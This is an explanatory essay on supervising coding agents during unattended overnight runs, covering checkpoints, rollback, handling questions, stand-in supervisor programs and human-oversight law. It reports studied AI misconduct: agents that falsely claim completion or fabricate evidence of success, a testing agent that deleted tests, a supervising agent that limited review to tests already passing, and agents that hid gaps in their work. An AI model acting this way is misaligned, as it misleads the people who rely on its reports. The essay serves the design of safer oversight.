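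*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) checked 435 reports from everyday sessions in SWE-chat against the records of the work. It found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37% of the reports, though some were minor, such as a wrong count. Among 339 claims that agents had retracted after a user objected, 69% overstated what the work had achieved. In one case the agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests, uploaded the result and reported "Done", but it had uploaded to the wrong place, and the pull request was unchanged. This work would have met an end condition of "tests pass and the changes are uploaded". The condition should have been that the pull request contains the new version.

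A completed checklist can mislead in the same way. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) describes a user who asked an agent to verify a task item by item. The agent reported that all ten items were in place and the feature worked from end to end. When the user then tried to add an internet address, the attempt failed because the database lacked the necessary column.

Agents' admissions of failure seem more reliable than their claims of completion. In *AgentSWE* (2026), where agents had to build or improve other agents, the records contradicted nine reports, and in all nine the agent had claimed completion. The records contradicted none of the 21 reports in which the agent admitted partial completion or failure. The sample is small, but it suggests that a supervisor program can usually accept a report that work is unfinished and should test a claim that it is finished. Agents that control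 robots also make false claims of success. In *CodeActionBench* (2026), three such systems claimed success in 15%, 27% and 34% of their failed attempts.

A second model can compare a report with the record of the run. Yang and colleagues' detector found 87% of the unfaithful claims, and 91% of its alarms were justified. The same model found only 60% when the researchers simply asked it to look for such claims. But such a detector can't make up for a weak test. The web shop agent's report that all tests passed was true, but the tests had missed the yen error.

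### What an agent's own plan can leave out

An agent that writes the plan may also change the goal, and then it is steering as well as decomposing. Anthropic told its planner to be ambitious, and it turned the one-sentence request for a game maker into sixteen features, including music and an AI level designer. Such additions may be welcome in a demonstration, but the web shop's developer wouldn't want an agent to add a loyalty scheme overnight without being asked.

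Plans can also separate pieces of work that depend on each other. *Tracking State Footprints* (Mraz, Şerban and colleagues, 2026) describes a change to Django, a framework for building websites. One agent removes an outdated option from a central component, and three others then update the code that uses it. The first agent also deletes a stored value that one of the others still needs in a rarely used part of the program. Every agent completes its own task, but the combined code fails its tests. The agents work in the right order, but the plan doesn't record which data each task will read.

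People also overlook such dependencies, as they did when they wrote the plan that the researchers tested for this job. Running its tasks in parallel took about 40% less time than running them in sequence, but it introduced errors. The researchers then gave the failed plan to a model, which identified the missing dependencies. The repaired plan worked and was still 1.23 times as fast as the sequential run. The timings are averages of five runs on a single job.

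A common precaution is to give each agent its own files to change, as the instructions reproduced in *System Optimizations for Cost-Efficient Agent Harnesses* (2026) require. This stops agents from overwriting each other's work, but it wouldn't have prevented the Django failure, in which one agent needed something that another had deleted. *When Parallelism Pays Off* (2026) instead divides the code according to which parts depend on each other. This made the work up to 2.1 times as fast and raised the share of tests passed. If it isn't clear whether two tasks depend on each other, running them in sequence is safer overnight because, as *From Agent Loops to Structured Graphs* (2026) points out, an unnecessary dependency only makes the work take longer.

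The web shop's plan has a similar weak point. A refund has to look up the original payment, so refunds could fail if one agent changes how checkout stores payments while another writes refunds for the old format. Both agents' work could still pass its own tests, but a final check that buys a mug and then refunds the purchase would expose the fault.

Information can also get lost when one agent passes work to another. *Beyond the All-in-One Agent* (2026) describes an agent that delegated the testing of a code branch before creating the branch. Failures can also go unreported. *Lost in Delegation* (2026) describes an agent that couldn't open a page on the World Bank's website and didn't report this, so the agent in charge kept sending it similar requests. Smyth and colleagues found that agents covered more files when they had to delegate, but every model tested still failed to disclose the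 gap in at least 83% of its incomplete reviews.

The person's limits can disappear in the same way. Suppose the developer has written "Not on the live database" and the planner gives another agent the task "Convert the stored orders to the new format." The limit isn't in the second agent's conversation, so neither that agent nor a permission checker that reads only that conversation can apply it. Even a single agent can lose the limit when the harness condenses a long conversation. *The Horizon Gap* explains that this happens because the limit seems irrelevant until the agent violates it. The harness can reduce this risk by copying the developer's limits word for word into every subtask and every condensed record. It can also withhold the live database's password from all the agents.

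## Recovering: returning to a usable state

When the conversion script failed halfway, the web shop's developer wrote, "Restore the test copy from the 6 p.m. backup and carry on from the finished checkout." The developer had already noticed that the test shop no longer started and had decided which state to return to. The developer named two points in time because the stored orders go back to 6 p.m., while the code stays as it was when checkout passed its tests.

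The message doesn't specify what to do differently. If the agent reran the script unchanged, it would probably fail in the same place. A supervisor program has to detect that a run has failed, choose a state to return to, restore it, and change something before the next attempt.

### How long an error stays hidden

Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Failure as a Process*, studied how failures develop on Terminal-Bench, a collection of tasks that agents carry out by typing commands. They combined seven models with three harnesses and examined 1,184 failed runs on 89 tasks. In each run they marked three points:

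- the *decisive error*, which in hindsight determined the failure
- *lock-in*, after which the agent never got back on course
- the first visible sign that something was wrong

Claude Opus 4.6 drafted the labels. Two people then independently read each failed run in full and decided the final labels together. They agreed closely on all three points (weighted kappa of at least 0.94).

In half of the failed runs, the agent had made the decisive error by step 7, and the run had become unrecoverable by around step 12. The first visible failure typically came around step 16. In one run, the agent tried to switch to the folder that held a project's version history at step 2. The command failed without an error message, and the agent built an entire website in the wrong folder. It discovered the mistake at step 23, when it tried to save the work to the project's history.

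"Unrecoverable" only means that the agent didn't recover. The finished web pages still existed, so a person could have moved them to the right folder. The medians also overstate how long the opportunity to step in lasted. The median gap between the decisive error and lock-in within a run was one step, and 39% of runs had no gap. This favours supervisors such as HiSentinel that act before an error takes effect.

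A harness that keeps only its latest checkpoint, or saved state, would often restore the error along with everything else. At step 16 it typically needs a state from before step 7, so it should keep a series of checkpoints that reaches back to the start. Saving them is fairly quick. According to *DeltaBox* (2026), two common sandboxes take about a second per checkpoint, so saving after each of 500 tool calls would add less than ten minutes to a night's work. If checkpoints are far apart, the agent has to repeat more steps after a failure. In a synthetic test in *DART* (2026), an agent had to repeat twelve steps without checkpoints, four with a single checkpoint and one with finer spacing.

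The models in the Terminal-Bench study date from 2025, and newer ones may notice errors sooner. The study also left out 1,197 of 5,040 planned runs because they ended abnormally, mostly through faults in the infrastructure or harness. Some of those runs might have needed only a restart.

### Noticing that the run has failed

Having a second model monitor the run doesn't solve late discovery. Zhao and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 the beginnings of runs and asked whether each run was already past lock-in. It flagged at most 8.7% of failures before that point. Giving it the task's requirements raised the share of locked-in runs it caught from 18% to 29%.

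An outside test can help even if it reports only that something failed. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Cuadron and Gupta (2026) gave ten current models chains of 20 programming requests, each building on the code from the previous ones. Left alone, the agents completed 51% of the chains and fixed only 14% to 33% of the test failures that arose. When the harness reported "verification failed" after each failed request and allowed one repair, they completed 59%. The repairs also raised the share of chains in which a previously passing test broke by 3 to 9 percentage points.

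In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026), 68 of 95 failed runs contained evidence contradicting the agent's mistaken belief before the failure. The agents acted on that evidence in seven of those runs. When they did respond to a problem, they usually changed the next action but kept the belief that had caused the problem, so it came back in another form. A language model made these judgments, and Wang and colleagues did not have people check them.

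### Why asking again may not help

If the agent has concluded that the yen has a smaller unit and written code based on that, both the conclusion and the code remain in the conversation when the supervisor writes "try again". The model may then treat the conclusion as a fact.

Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Drag*, tested this on eight kinds of reasoning problems. They gave 11 models a problem either alone or with one or two wrong solutions, and told the models to check these before answering. Accuracy typically fell by 10 to 20 percentage points. On one set of competition problems, a single wrong solution reduced GPT-5's accuracy from 87.5% to 81.7% and that of a small open model, GPT-OSS-20B, from 51.9% to 18.8%. In a number puzzle, the new answers were also similar in structure to the wrong ones.

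Open models still showed the drop even when told in the instructions that the solution was wrong. The tasks involved no tools, and the strongest models lost little, so the effect on a current coding agent could be small.

*Why Retrying Fails* (2026) expresses the advantage of a clean start as a formula. Suppose an attempt succeeds with probability *p*₀ in a clean conversation and *p*₁ in one that contains a failed attempt. The probability that at least one of *K* attempts succeeds is then

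clean restarts: 1 − (1 − *p*₀)ᴷ

same conversation: 1 − (1 − *p*₀)(1 − *p*₁)ᴷ⁻¹

With the paper's values, *p*₀ = 0.761 and *p*₁ = 0.113, at least one of three clean attempts succeeds 99% of the time, compared with 81% for three attempts in the same conversation. But the formula assumes that every clean attempt has the same chance of success as the first, and a task that has failed once is more likely to be hard.

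Starting a new conversation also doesn't repair the files. Cuadron and Gupta started each request in a new conversation, yet requests on broken code still failed about twice as often as requests on sound code.

Clearing everything is risky too, because the failed attempt contains information. In *Same Error, Different Recovery* (2026), removing the failed exchange from the conversation exposed a new problem in which models failed to stop. A short note about what went wrong may preserve the useful information. Even general guidance can help. In one experiment in *Rethinking Self-Repair in Code-as-Policy Agents* (2026), agents that act by writing short programs solved 73.1% of cases with plain retries and 95.6% when the retries included a fixed template of advice.

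### Choosing how far to go back

AgentRewind, a system by Zhuang, Chen and colleagues (2026), lets an agent that is stuck ask to rewind to an earlier checkpoint. Before each decision by the model, the system records the conversation and any changes to the files in the agent's workspace. When the agent asks to rewind, it receives a list of checkpoints with short descriptions, chooses one and writes a note about what it has learned. The harness then restores the files and the conversation to that point and adds the note.

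AgentRewind was tested on 82 engineering tasks, each with a hidden list of requirements. After each submission, a program showed the agent the first requirement it had not met. GPT-5.4 completed 87.8% of the tasks with AgentRewind and 62.2% when it just carried on after these messages.

| Version of AgentRewind | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| Complete | 87.8% |
| Without restoring the conversation | 65.9% |
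| Without the note | 51.2% |
| Without restoring the files | 43.9% |

An incomplete rewind can be worse than not rewinding at all. When rewound without the note or the restored files, the agent completed fewer tasks than the one that carried on without rewinding. If the harness rewinds only the conversation, the agent continues from an outdated account of the files.

One task shows why the choice of checkpoint matters. The agent had to repair a program library for astronomical images and then catalogue a set of images, leaving six deliberately damaged test files unchanged. In all three versions of the run that Zhuang and colleagues describe, the agent had trouble with the later steps:

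- The agent that carried on ran the cataloguing program with a wrong setting, which overwrote the six files. It tried to recreate them but couldn't reproduce their exact contents.
- The agent that restarted from the beginning got the original files back each time but lost its finished repairs. It never met all the requirements in 26 restarts.
- The agent with AgentRewind made the same mistake with the setting, then returned to the moment just before cataloguing. It kept the repairs, recovered the files and completed the task.

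The right checkpoint is therefore the latest one that doesn't yet contain the mistake. On a second set of tasks, agents completed 70.8% when they restarted, 78.7% when they carried on and 83.1% when they rewound. *PAUSE* found a similar advantage in reusing earlier work. Of the 223 failed runs that resumed with a stronger model's plan, 79 succeeded. Restarting from scratch with the same plan led to 81 successes but took twice as many model calls.

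Restoring a checkpoint does not help if the fault was there from the start. Wang and colleagues judged that restoring the agent's own state would have been enough in 35 of their 95 failed runs. In 56, the fault was in the plan, the task description or a rule about when to stop, and a restored agent would have followed it again.

### What can be undone

How to undo an action depends on what it changed. Suppose the developer has gone home and the agent takes four actions between eleven and one o'clock while working on refunds.

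| What the agent does | How to undo it | What may remain |
|---|---|---|
| Rewrites the refund code so that it no longer works | Restore the files from version control or a checkpoint | Nothing, if a good version exists |
| Converts half of the orders on the test copy | Cancel the transaction, or restore a backup | The backup lacks everything that happened after it |
| Charges a real customer 500 yen while testing | Refund the charge | Two entries on the customer's statement, and perhaps a fee |
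| Emails the bookkeeper that the old transaction numbers are going away | Nothing, once the bookkeeper has read it | Whatever the bookkeeper does about it |

Version control restores files the agent has saved to the project's history, but not running programs, databases or files outside the project. A checkpoint of the whole sandbox covers more, including running programs, but it must be stored where the agent can't damage it. *Terminal Agents* (2026) describes an agent that broke a system component nearly every command needed, and then couldn't run the commands to repair that component.

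A transaction groups changes to a database so that either all of them take effect or none do. If the conversion script had used one, its failure would have left every order in the old format. Once a transaction is complete, though, the database can no longer cancel it. Restoring a backup is harmless on the test copy, but on the live database it would also delete the orders customers had placed since six o'clock.

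To undo the charge, the agent needs a *compensating action*, a new action that reverses the effect of an earlier one. When a job has several such effects, the usual method is to prepare a compensating action for each step and run them in reverse order. Database researchers call this a saga. Compensation isn't always possible, so *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) sorts actions in advance into those that can be compensated fully, partly or not at all, and requires explicit permission for the last group.

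The email belongs in that group. A second email can correct the first, but the bookkeeper may already have changed the nightly collection. Few actions seem irreversible (0.8% of those in Anthropic's sample), so it may be practical to hold them all until morning. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites work in which the harness buffered outgoing actions and checked them before release, which reduced irreversible mistakes.

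Restoring the files to their eleven o'clock state can erase the record of the charge, and the agent might then make the charge again. Payment companies often guard against repeated requests with an *idempotency key*, a label that lets them recognise a request they have already processed. But as Wang and colleagues point out, an agent's model writes the request anew each time, so a key based on the request's wording may not match. The harness can instead form the key from the order number and the purpose of the payment. It can also keep its list of outside effects where a rollback can't erase it.

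### Systems with an undo function

Rollback functions are still uncommon. *Always-On Agents* (2026) surveyed 435 works on agents with lasting memory and found a rollback mechanism of any kind in 27.

Planarian, by Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), is one of the few systems that restore local and outside state together. When it takes a checkpoint, it freezes the agent's sandbox, saves the files and running programs, and records how many requests the agent has sent to outside services. All these requests pass through an intermediary program. If the agent changes a row in a database, the intermediary saves the old values in the same transaction as the change. To roll back, Planarian restores these values in reverse order, then restores the sandbox. It keeps the conversation and adds a notice of the rollback.

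Planarian rejects any request that it can't compensate, so it also works as a gate. It would block the email to the bookkeeper. The prototype can compensate only database requests, and its guarantee holds only if nobody else is changing the same data, which wouldn't be true of a live shop. On 50 database tasks, the whole procedure, with a checkpoint after every request and a rollback at the end, added 3% to the running time. The tests didn't measure how often undoing rescued a job. In a Mario game, where mistakes don't affect customers, an agent that could return to earlier moments scored 15 times as high as one that couldn't.

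AgentRewind has better evidence that it helps failed runs recover. Zhuang and colleagues took 50 runs that had failed the same requirement five times in a row and continued each one in two ways. Four succeeded when the agent was asked to try something different and carried on, and 15 succeeded with AgentRewind. But AgentRewind restores only files in the workspace, and it depends on an outside program to report that a requirement is unmet, so it would have missed the yen problem, which the web shop's tests did not check for.

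*POLAR* (2026) summarises two other designs that prepare for effects on outside systems. SagaLLM writes the compensating actions when it plans the job. In STRATUS, a separate agent receives a list of the executed actions and reverses them if a measure of the system's condition gets worse.

### Restarts after timeouts and crashes

Some failures, such as a dropped connection, a service that takes too long to answer or a computer restart, have nothing to do with the agent's reasoning. Repeating the same request is often the right response, provided that running it twice does no harm. *HippoCamp* (2026), a test of agents on personal computers, repeats a run after a timeout, a tool failure, or an empty or unreadable answer, but never because a valid answer was wrong.

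Agents already handle many short interruptions themselves. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) added automatic retries to a harness, with at most three attempts and waits of one and two seconds. Task success didn't change significantly. In the test with temporary sandbox failures, the agent had recovered in all 102 runs without the automatic retries.

A harness crash is more serious, because the harness has to work out which steps were complete. Khan (2026), in *Resume Means Resume*, tested five widely used frameworks for building agents and found that no two behaved alike. LangGraph didn't repeat finished work after a pause for approval, but it did after an abrupt crash. CrewAI repeated completed steps, contrary to its documentation, and pydantic-graph couldn't resume after a crash in the middle of a step.

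Khan also had several processes resume the same paused run at once, and usually each of them carried out the approved action. In the web shop, a customer could receive several refunds from one approval. A shared record that lets only the first process use the approval fixed the problem.

A crash can also be mistaken for a result. Wang and colleagues found that in 26 of 58 runs from one multi-agent system, the model provider's content filter rejected a request and ended the run. In 25 of those runs, the harness then printed a "final answer" that no agent had written, so a developer who found it in the morning would have no reason to look for a crash.

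### Stopping and handing over

Ending a run also counts as recovery if it leaves the work in a usable state. Agents rarely do this on their own. In the Terminal-Bench study, only 18% of failed runs ended soon after lock-in. Another 24% kept repairing the wrong problem, and these runs accounted for 39% of all wasted steps. In 26% of failed runs, the agent fabricated evidence of success, usually at or after lock-in.

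The harness therefore has to set the limits. A limit on money or time caps the total loss, while a limit on repeated failures can end a hopeless run much sooner. Successful recoveries on Terminal-Bench took a median of 5 steps and failed ones 12, so a long repair is a reason to question the diagnosis. AgentRewind's tests ended a run when the same requirement failed five times in a row, similar to how auto mode reacts to repeated denials. The harness must keep these counts outside the state it restores, or every rollback would reset them and the agent could keep retrying indefinitely.

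Reboot, a system by Wang, Paulsen and colleagues (2026) that translates C programs to Rust, has more detailed rules. After each attempt, the agent reports its status, and other agents compare that report with the tests and the history of earlier attempts.

| Situation | Response |
|---|---|
| The agent crashes or hangs | Resume or restart it, and ask the user if that fails |
| It reports more work to do, and the tests are improving | Continue |
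| It reports being blocked | Suggest a next step |
| It repeats the same status without progress | Suggest a next step or ask the user |
| It claims to be done, but the checks fail | Send it back with the faults, and ask the user if it keeps claiming success |
| It claims that the task is impossible | Always ask the user |

Reboot translated six programs in runs of 28 to 90 hours. Each run needed between one and eleven interventions of about five minutes. This takes very little human work, but somebody has to be available to do it.

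Before a run stops, the harness should undo what it safely can and leave a record that lets a person resume without reading the whole conversation. For the web shop, it might look like this:

```
Stopped:         01:40. The refund test failed five times in a row.
Live shop:       Still running the old version.
Resume from:     Code with checkout finished (18:52).
                 Test database restored from the 18:00 backup.
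Undone:          Charge of 500 yen to a customer, refunded 01:12.
Can't be undone: Email to the bookkeeper, sent 00:37. Copy attached.
Already tried:   Two changes to the refund code. Both still fail
                 to find the original payment.
Needed from you: Explain the email to the bookkeeper.
Spent:           $38 of $50.
```

The harness can fill in most of these lines from its own logs, which is safer than relying on an agent that has just failed. Only the agent can explain why it made its two changes, but the developer should treat that explanation as a guess. The line about the email is the most urgent, because the bookkeeper may start work before the developer does.

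## When nobody can answer: questions, stand-ins and responsibility

An agent often needs someone to answer a question before it can continue. Suppose the web shop's agent finds at 11 p.m. that the new payment library has no field for the old transaction numbers. It can't tell whether anyone still needs them, and the developer won't read the question until nine the next morning.

| Option | What the agent does about the numbers | Main weakness |
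|---|---|---|
| Guess and record the guess | Drops them and lists the decision in the morning report | Later work may build on a wrong guess |
| Do other work first | Leaves this part unfinished and works on something else | It may run out of work that doesn't depend on the answer |
| Take the reversible option | Keeps them in an extra column, which the developer can delete | Some choices have no reversible option |
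| Ask a stand-in | Asks a supervisor program that can search the developer's old messages | The stand-in may not know, or may have no right to decide |
| Stop | Saves its work and ends the run | Nothing more happens until morning |

Here the extra column is clearly the best choice, because it has almost no downside and the developer can still decide either way. When every option has a downside, the agent has to compare a possible mistake with a certain delay.

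### When waiting is worth the delay

Let *p* be the chance that a guess is wrong, *C* the cost of a wrong guess and *W* the cost of waiting for the answer. The agent should wait if

*pC* > *W*

Suppose the agent's guess has a 10% chance of being wrong and waiting for an answer would take 10 hours. If a mistake would take 5 hours to repair, guessing loses 0.1 × 5 = 0.5 hours on average, so the agent should guess. If a mistake would take 200 hours to repair, guessing loses 20 hours on average, so the agent should wait. The two choices are equally good when a mistake would take 100 hours to repair.

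The other options in the table change these numbers. If the agent can fill seven of the ten hours with useful work, waiting loses only three hours, and the agent should wait whenever a mistake would waste more than 30. A reversible choice lowers *C*. A stand-in lowers *p*, and if it cut the chance of error from 10% to 4%, the 200-hour mistake would waste 8 hours on average, less than the ten-hour wait, so the agent could go ahead.

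The rule assumes that the person's answer will be right. If the person errs with probability *q*, the agent should wait only if (*p* − *q*)*C* > *W*. With a 5% chance of a wrong answer, waiting to avoid the 200-hour mistake only breaks even, so it may not be worth losing a night's work to wait for a hurried reply at nine in the morning.

An agent can use the rule to settle what the person probably wants, but not to create permission, such as the shop owner's agreement to a release. The rule also adds up harms that fall on different people, such as the developer's lost night and a customer's double charge, and somebody has to estimate *p* and *C*. In *Structured Uncertainty guided Clarification for LLM Agents*, Suri, Mathur and colleagues develop a formal criterion for which questions an agent should ask and when it should stop. They separate uncertainty about what the user wants, which the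 user can settle, from uncertainty in the model's predictions, which the user often can't help with.

Agents don't seem to give much weight on their own to the damage a mistake could do. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) tested five configurations of three coding agents (Claude Code, Codex and OpenCode) on 69 families of tasks modelled on real incidents in running software. It varied how clear the request was, how clearly it identified its target and how much damage a mistake could do. Unclear targets were the main reason agents acted on the wrong thing. Signs of greater possible damage had only a weak effect, whereas an agent that followed the rule would become more cautious as *C* grew. It is therefore safer for the developer to decide in advance which kinds of action must wait.

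### Whether agents notice that a detail is missing

The rule helps only if the agent realises it is guessing. *Ask or Assume?* (Edwards and Schuster, 2026) tested this on a version of SWE-bench in which the bug reports lacked critical details. In the best design, a separate agent followed the run and looked for gaps while the main agent worked on the code. Daniel Vaughan's *When Coding Agents Should Ask Instead of Guess* (2026) summarises the results for two models.

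| Version | Solved, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Solved, Kimi K2.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Details missing, no questions allowed | 54.8% | – |
| Details missing, one agent that can ask | 61.2% | 61.6% |
| Details missing, separate agent looks for gaps | 69.4% | 69.4% |
| Full description | 70.4% | 72.8% |

With the separate agent, Claude asked questions on 68.8% of the tasks, about three per task. It solved 66% of these tasks, compared with 44% for the version that couldn't ask (calculated from Daniel Vaughan's percentages). On the tasks where Claude chose not to ask, the two versions did about equally well (77% and 78%). So Claude mostly asked on the tasks where it needed the answers.

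Kimi reached the same overall score but asked questions on 87% of the tasks, nearly nine on each. This did no harm in the benchmark because the answers came during the run. At night, every needless question could stop the work or add to the pile the developer has to read in the morning.

Only 41.8% of Claude's questions came in the early part of a run, so a developer who stays for the first half hour to answer questions would miss more than half of them. The researchers made the benchmark's gaps by removing text, so it covers only details that somebody had once written down, not preferences that a user forms only on seeing the result.

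Other tests are less encouraging. In *Ambig-SWE* (2025), models struggled to tell complete instructions from incomplete ones, and changing the prompt helped only a little. *CONTRA* (2026) reports that methods that let the model decide whether to ask, including the one by Edwards and Schuster, often miss necessary questions. Its own method looks for questions whose answers would change what the code does. With a limit of five questions, it balanced asking necessary questions against avoiding needless ones better than three other methods, for each of four agents, including one based on GPT-5.5. This fits the rule, since an answer isn't worth waiting for if the agent would write the same code whatever the answer was.

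### A stand-in that answers for the user

Reboot, a system by Wang and colleagues, translates C programs to Rust. When the agent in charge of a translation can't resolve a problem, it escalates the problem to a second agent, the "User Delegator", which either answers on the user's behalf or passes the problem on.

In six translations, the stand-in received 125 escalations and settled 96 (77%). These were recurring problems with a known remedy, such as an answer in the wrong format, a temporary failure of an outside service, or a limit on attempts that needed resetting. The other 29 went to the user, played by one of the researchers.

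| What the user had to settle | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| What the task required | 10 | An agent had reported success with 100 of 107 tests passing |
| How to proceed | 7 | The agents had used up their ten rounds but were still making progress |
| An agent off course | 6 | A testing agent had deleted 21 tests instead of copying them |
| A design choice | 3 | Which functions the new version could do without |
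| A technical failure | 3 | An agent's answer had exceeded the length limit |

The stand-in saved a lot of waiting. The largest translation took about 90 hours, not counting time spent waiting for the user, and produced 40 escalations. If each had waited eight hours for a person, that would have added 320 hours. With the same wait, the 11 that reached the user would still have added 88 hours, nearly doubling the length of the run.

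Many of the user's answers could have become standing rules. The paper's appendix reproduces all 29 replies, and in 11 of them the user told the agents that they could take as many rounds or as much time as they needed. Seven of the 11 come from a single translation. If somebody had recorded this answer as a general rule after the first time, the stand-in could have given it. Wang and colleagues likewise think that better instructions could in principle remove most of the interventions, apart from the design choices.

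Other answers are harder to turn into rules. While simplifying a program, the agents had to keep test coverage, the share of the code that the tests run, roughly constant, and they had a routine for drops of up to 6%. In one translation, the user let the work proceed with a 12.4% drop after a few more attempts. In another, the user rejected an 11.1% drop and told the agents to recheck 125 deleted tests one by one. Both decisions may have been right, but a rule with a single percentage cutoff could not have produced both.

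In one design choice, the user worked out what they wanted during the work. The translation was meant to contain no "unsafe" code, meaning code that Rust's compiler can't fully check. An agent reported that this was impossible for some functions of the operating system. The user disagreed, asked for safe replacements and allowed the program to crash in rare cases. When four unsafe passages remained, the user decided that the new version should refuse two of the functions with a clear error message, and explicitly accepted that it would be less compatible with the original. A stand-in could have proposed this compromise, but adopting it would have meant giving up something the user had asked for.

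Wang and colleagues don't report how many of the 96 answers the user would have agreed with, so the 77% is not an accuracy rate. The finished translations passed every test the agents had, but only 62% to 92% of a separate set the agents had never seen. Wang and colleagues don't connect any of these failures to the stand-in.

### How often designers include an approval step

Outside programming, many people build automations that have no step for a person. In *Characterizing Large Language Model Agentic Workflows*, Tang, Zhou and Chen (2026) examined 6,003 public workflows from n8n, a platform for connecting applications by arranging blocks on a screen. All of the workflows use a language model, for example to sort emails or extract figures from invoices. The researchers traced the paths from the model's output to any outside action, such as sending a message or changing a database.

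| Path from the model to an outside action | Workflows | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Passes through a human approval step | 167 | 2.8% |
| Passes through automatic checks or branches | 2,509 | 41.8% |
| Direct | 1,592 | 26.5% |
| No such path found | 1,363 | 22.7% |
| Could not be traced | 372 | 6.2% |

Of the 4,268 workflows in which the model's output can reach an outside action, 3.9% have an approval step. This figure may overstate how common approval is, because a workflow is counted even if only one of its paths to an outside action requires approval.

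The count may also miss some human control. One workflow that Tang and colleagues describe saves its replies to incoming emails as drafts, which a person still has to send. A search for approval steps could overlook this. Public workflows are often demonstrations, and a company might add an approval step before using them with real customers.

One of the approval designs also covers what happens when the reviewer does not answer. A model improves a submitted text, and a reviewer receives it by email or Slack. If the reviewer approves the text, the workflow publishes it. If the reviewer rejects it, the workflow follows a separate path for rejected texts. If no answer comes in time, the workflow refers the matter to a manager. The specification of a gate needs a default like this, although at night the manager is probably unavailable too.

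### Can a program replace the person?

Auto mode and Auto-review already answer most approval requests without a person, and Reboot's stand-in answers other kinds of question. The argument that a program could take over supervision for the whole of an unattended run needs four premises:

1. The information that the supervisor needs exists before the run.
2. People can give permission in advance.
3. The supervisor program makes its mistakes independently of the agent's.
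4. Somebody remains answerable for what happens.

Zou, Huang and colleagues (2025) take the opposite position in *A Call for Collaborative Intelligence*. They argue that fully autonomous agents are premature because such agents are unreliable, misread ambiguous requests and leave it unclear who is responsible for harm. They say developers should build systems in which people keep answering questions, giving feedback and taking control when the stakes are high.

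**Information.** The repeated answers in Reboot support the premise, since the user knew before the run that time was not a constraint. The decision to drop two functions counts against it, because the user made that decision only after the agents had tried something else. Scale AI's *HiL-Dynamics* adds that there is always some context that people know but haven't written down, such as the purpose of a product or a business norm. A defender of the argument can answer that the supervisor only has to notice what it doesn't know and keep the choice open until morning, as with the extra column for the transaction numbers. That is a good reply for reversible choices, but models are uneven at noticing what they don't know.

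**Permission.** People often authorize actions they won't be present for, as when they tell their bank to pay the rent every month. The developer could call the shop's owner in the evening and then write, "Put it live tonight if purchases and refunds pass their tests in every currency." This is real permission, and a program can check the condition. But the developer and the owner would be approving any release that meets the condition, without seeing the version the agent finishes at 4 a.m. If that version passes the tests but breaks the bookkeeping, they will have approved something they would have refused if they had seen it. Advance permission works best where people can describe the acceptable outcomes and would accept the worst outcome that fits the description.

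**Independent mistakes.** Suppose an agent gets 10% of its steps wrong and a supervisor misses 20% of those errors. Then 2% of all steps are wrong and unnoticed. Now suppose that half of the agent's errors come from a misunderstanding that the supervisor shares, so that it misses all of them and 20% of the rest. The share rises to 6%:

0.1 × (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.06

Reboot, whose agents all use Claude Sonnet 4.5, provides an example of shared failure. Wang and colleagues tried to translate the largest program without first dividing it by features. In the first attempt, the translating agent called the original C program instead of translating it. The supervising agent then directed a real translation for a while, judged the task too complex and gave up. The researchers switched off its ability to give up and tried again. This time the supervising agent told the reviewers to check only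 the tests that already passed. The rule-based part of the harness did not flag this because the run had followed the prescribed order of steps. A fresh copy of the supervising agent then repeated the whole check and did the same thing.

People aren't fully independent either. A developer who reads only the agent's summary will believe its errors. In Anthropic's experiment, the human testers caught hardly any of the dangerous commands that auto mode had missed. A check's independence depends mostly on the evidence it uses. A test purchase in yen, made by a person or a program, can expose the price error, but a second model that reads the same code with the same mistaken assumption about the yen may miss it.

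**Answerability.** A program can't pay damages or lose its job. Zou and colleagues note that existing law doesn't treat agents as formally accountable, so after a mistake it may be unclear whether the system's developer or the organisation using it is responsible. They argue that responsibility is easier to assign when a person supervises. A defender can reply that somebody can be answerable without approving each step. The owner of a vending machine answers for it without watching every sale, and the web shop's developer could answer in the same way for the rules written at six o'clock. A supervisor can also be blamed for harm they had no real chance to prevent, for instance when an agent deletes a database within seconds. Either way, the harness should record which rule or approval allowed each action and who was responsible for it.

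The two sides also disagree about what to compare the program with. Its defenders compare it with actual human supervision, in which users approve nearly every permission prompt and most of Anthropic's testers let a clearly dangerous command through. A program that does better than this reduces harm even if it makes many mistakes.

The strongest answer to this is that inattentive supervision is a poor standard of comparison. The testers had to judge one routine prompt after another, which wastes human attention. People are more selective about whole plans, and a program such as Auto-review can leave them only a handful of questions to answer. A more demanding test would compare a program working alone with one that leaves a few well-explained decisions to an alert person. The studies of Auto-review and auto mode don't make that comparison for overnight work, where asking the person also means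 a long wait.

The premises apply separately to each action in a run. Restoring the test copy from its backup easily meets all four. The 4 a.m. release meets them only if the owner has agreed and the tests cover what matters. An email telling the bookkeeper that the old numbers are going away fails on information and permission, so it should wait.

### What Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires

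Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while the systems are in use. The Act's wording is "natural persons", so a supervisor program can't fill this role, though the provider can still build one in as a safeguard.

The people assigned to oversee such a system must be able to:

- understand what it can and can't do, and monitor it for faults and unexpected behaviour
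- stay aware of the tendency to rely too much on its output
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene, or stop the system so that it comes to rest in a safe state

These measures must be proportionate to the system's risks, autonomy and context of use. Article 26 also requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Giving this role to an employee who clicks "allow" without time to read would be hard to reconcile with either article.

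Article 14 applies only to high-risk systems, which fall into two groups. The first covers systems for sensitive uses listed in the act's Annex III, such as recruitment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. Some systems in these fields are exempt, for instance if they perform only a narrow procedural task and don't profile people. The second covers AI that is a safety component of certain regulated products, such as machinery or medical devices, or is itself such a product, if the product needs an outside safety assessment. Most work by coding agents, such as replacing a web shop's payment library, falls into neither group. An agent that sorts job applications overnight would normally fall into the first.

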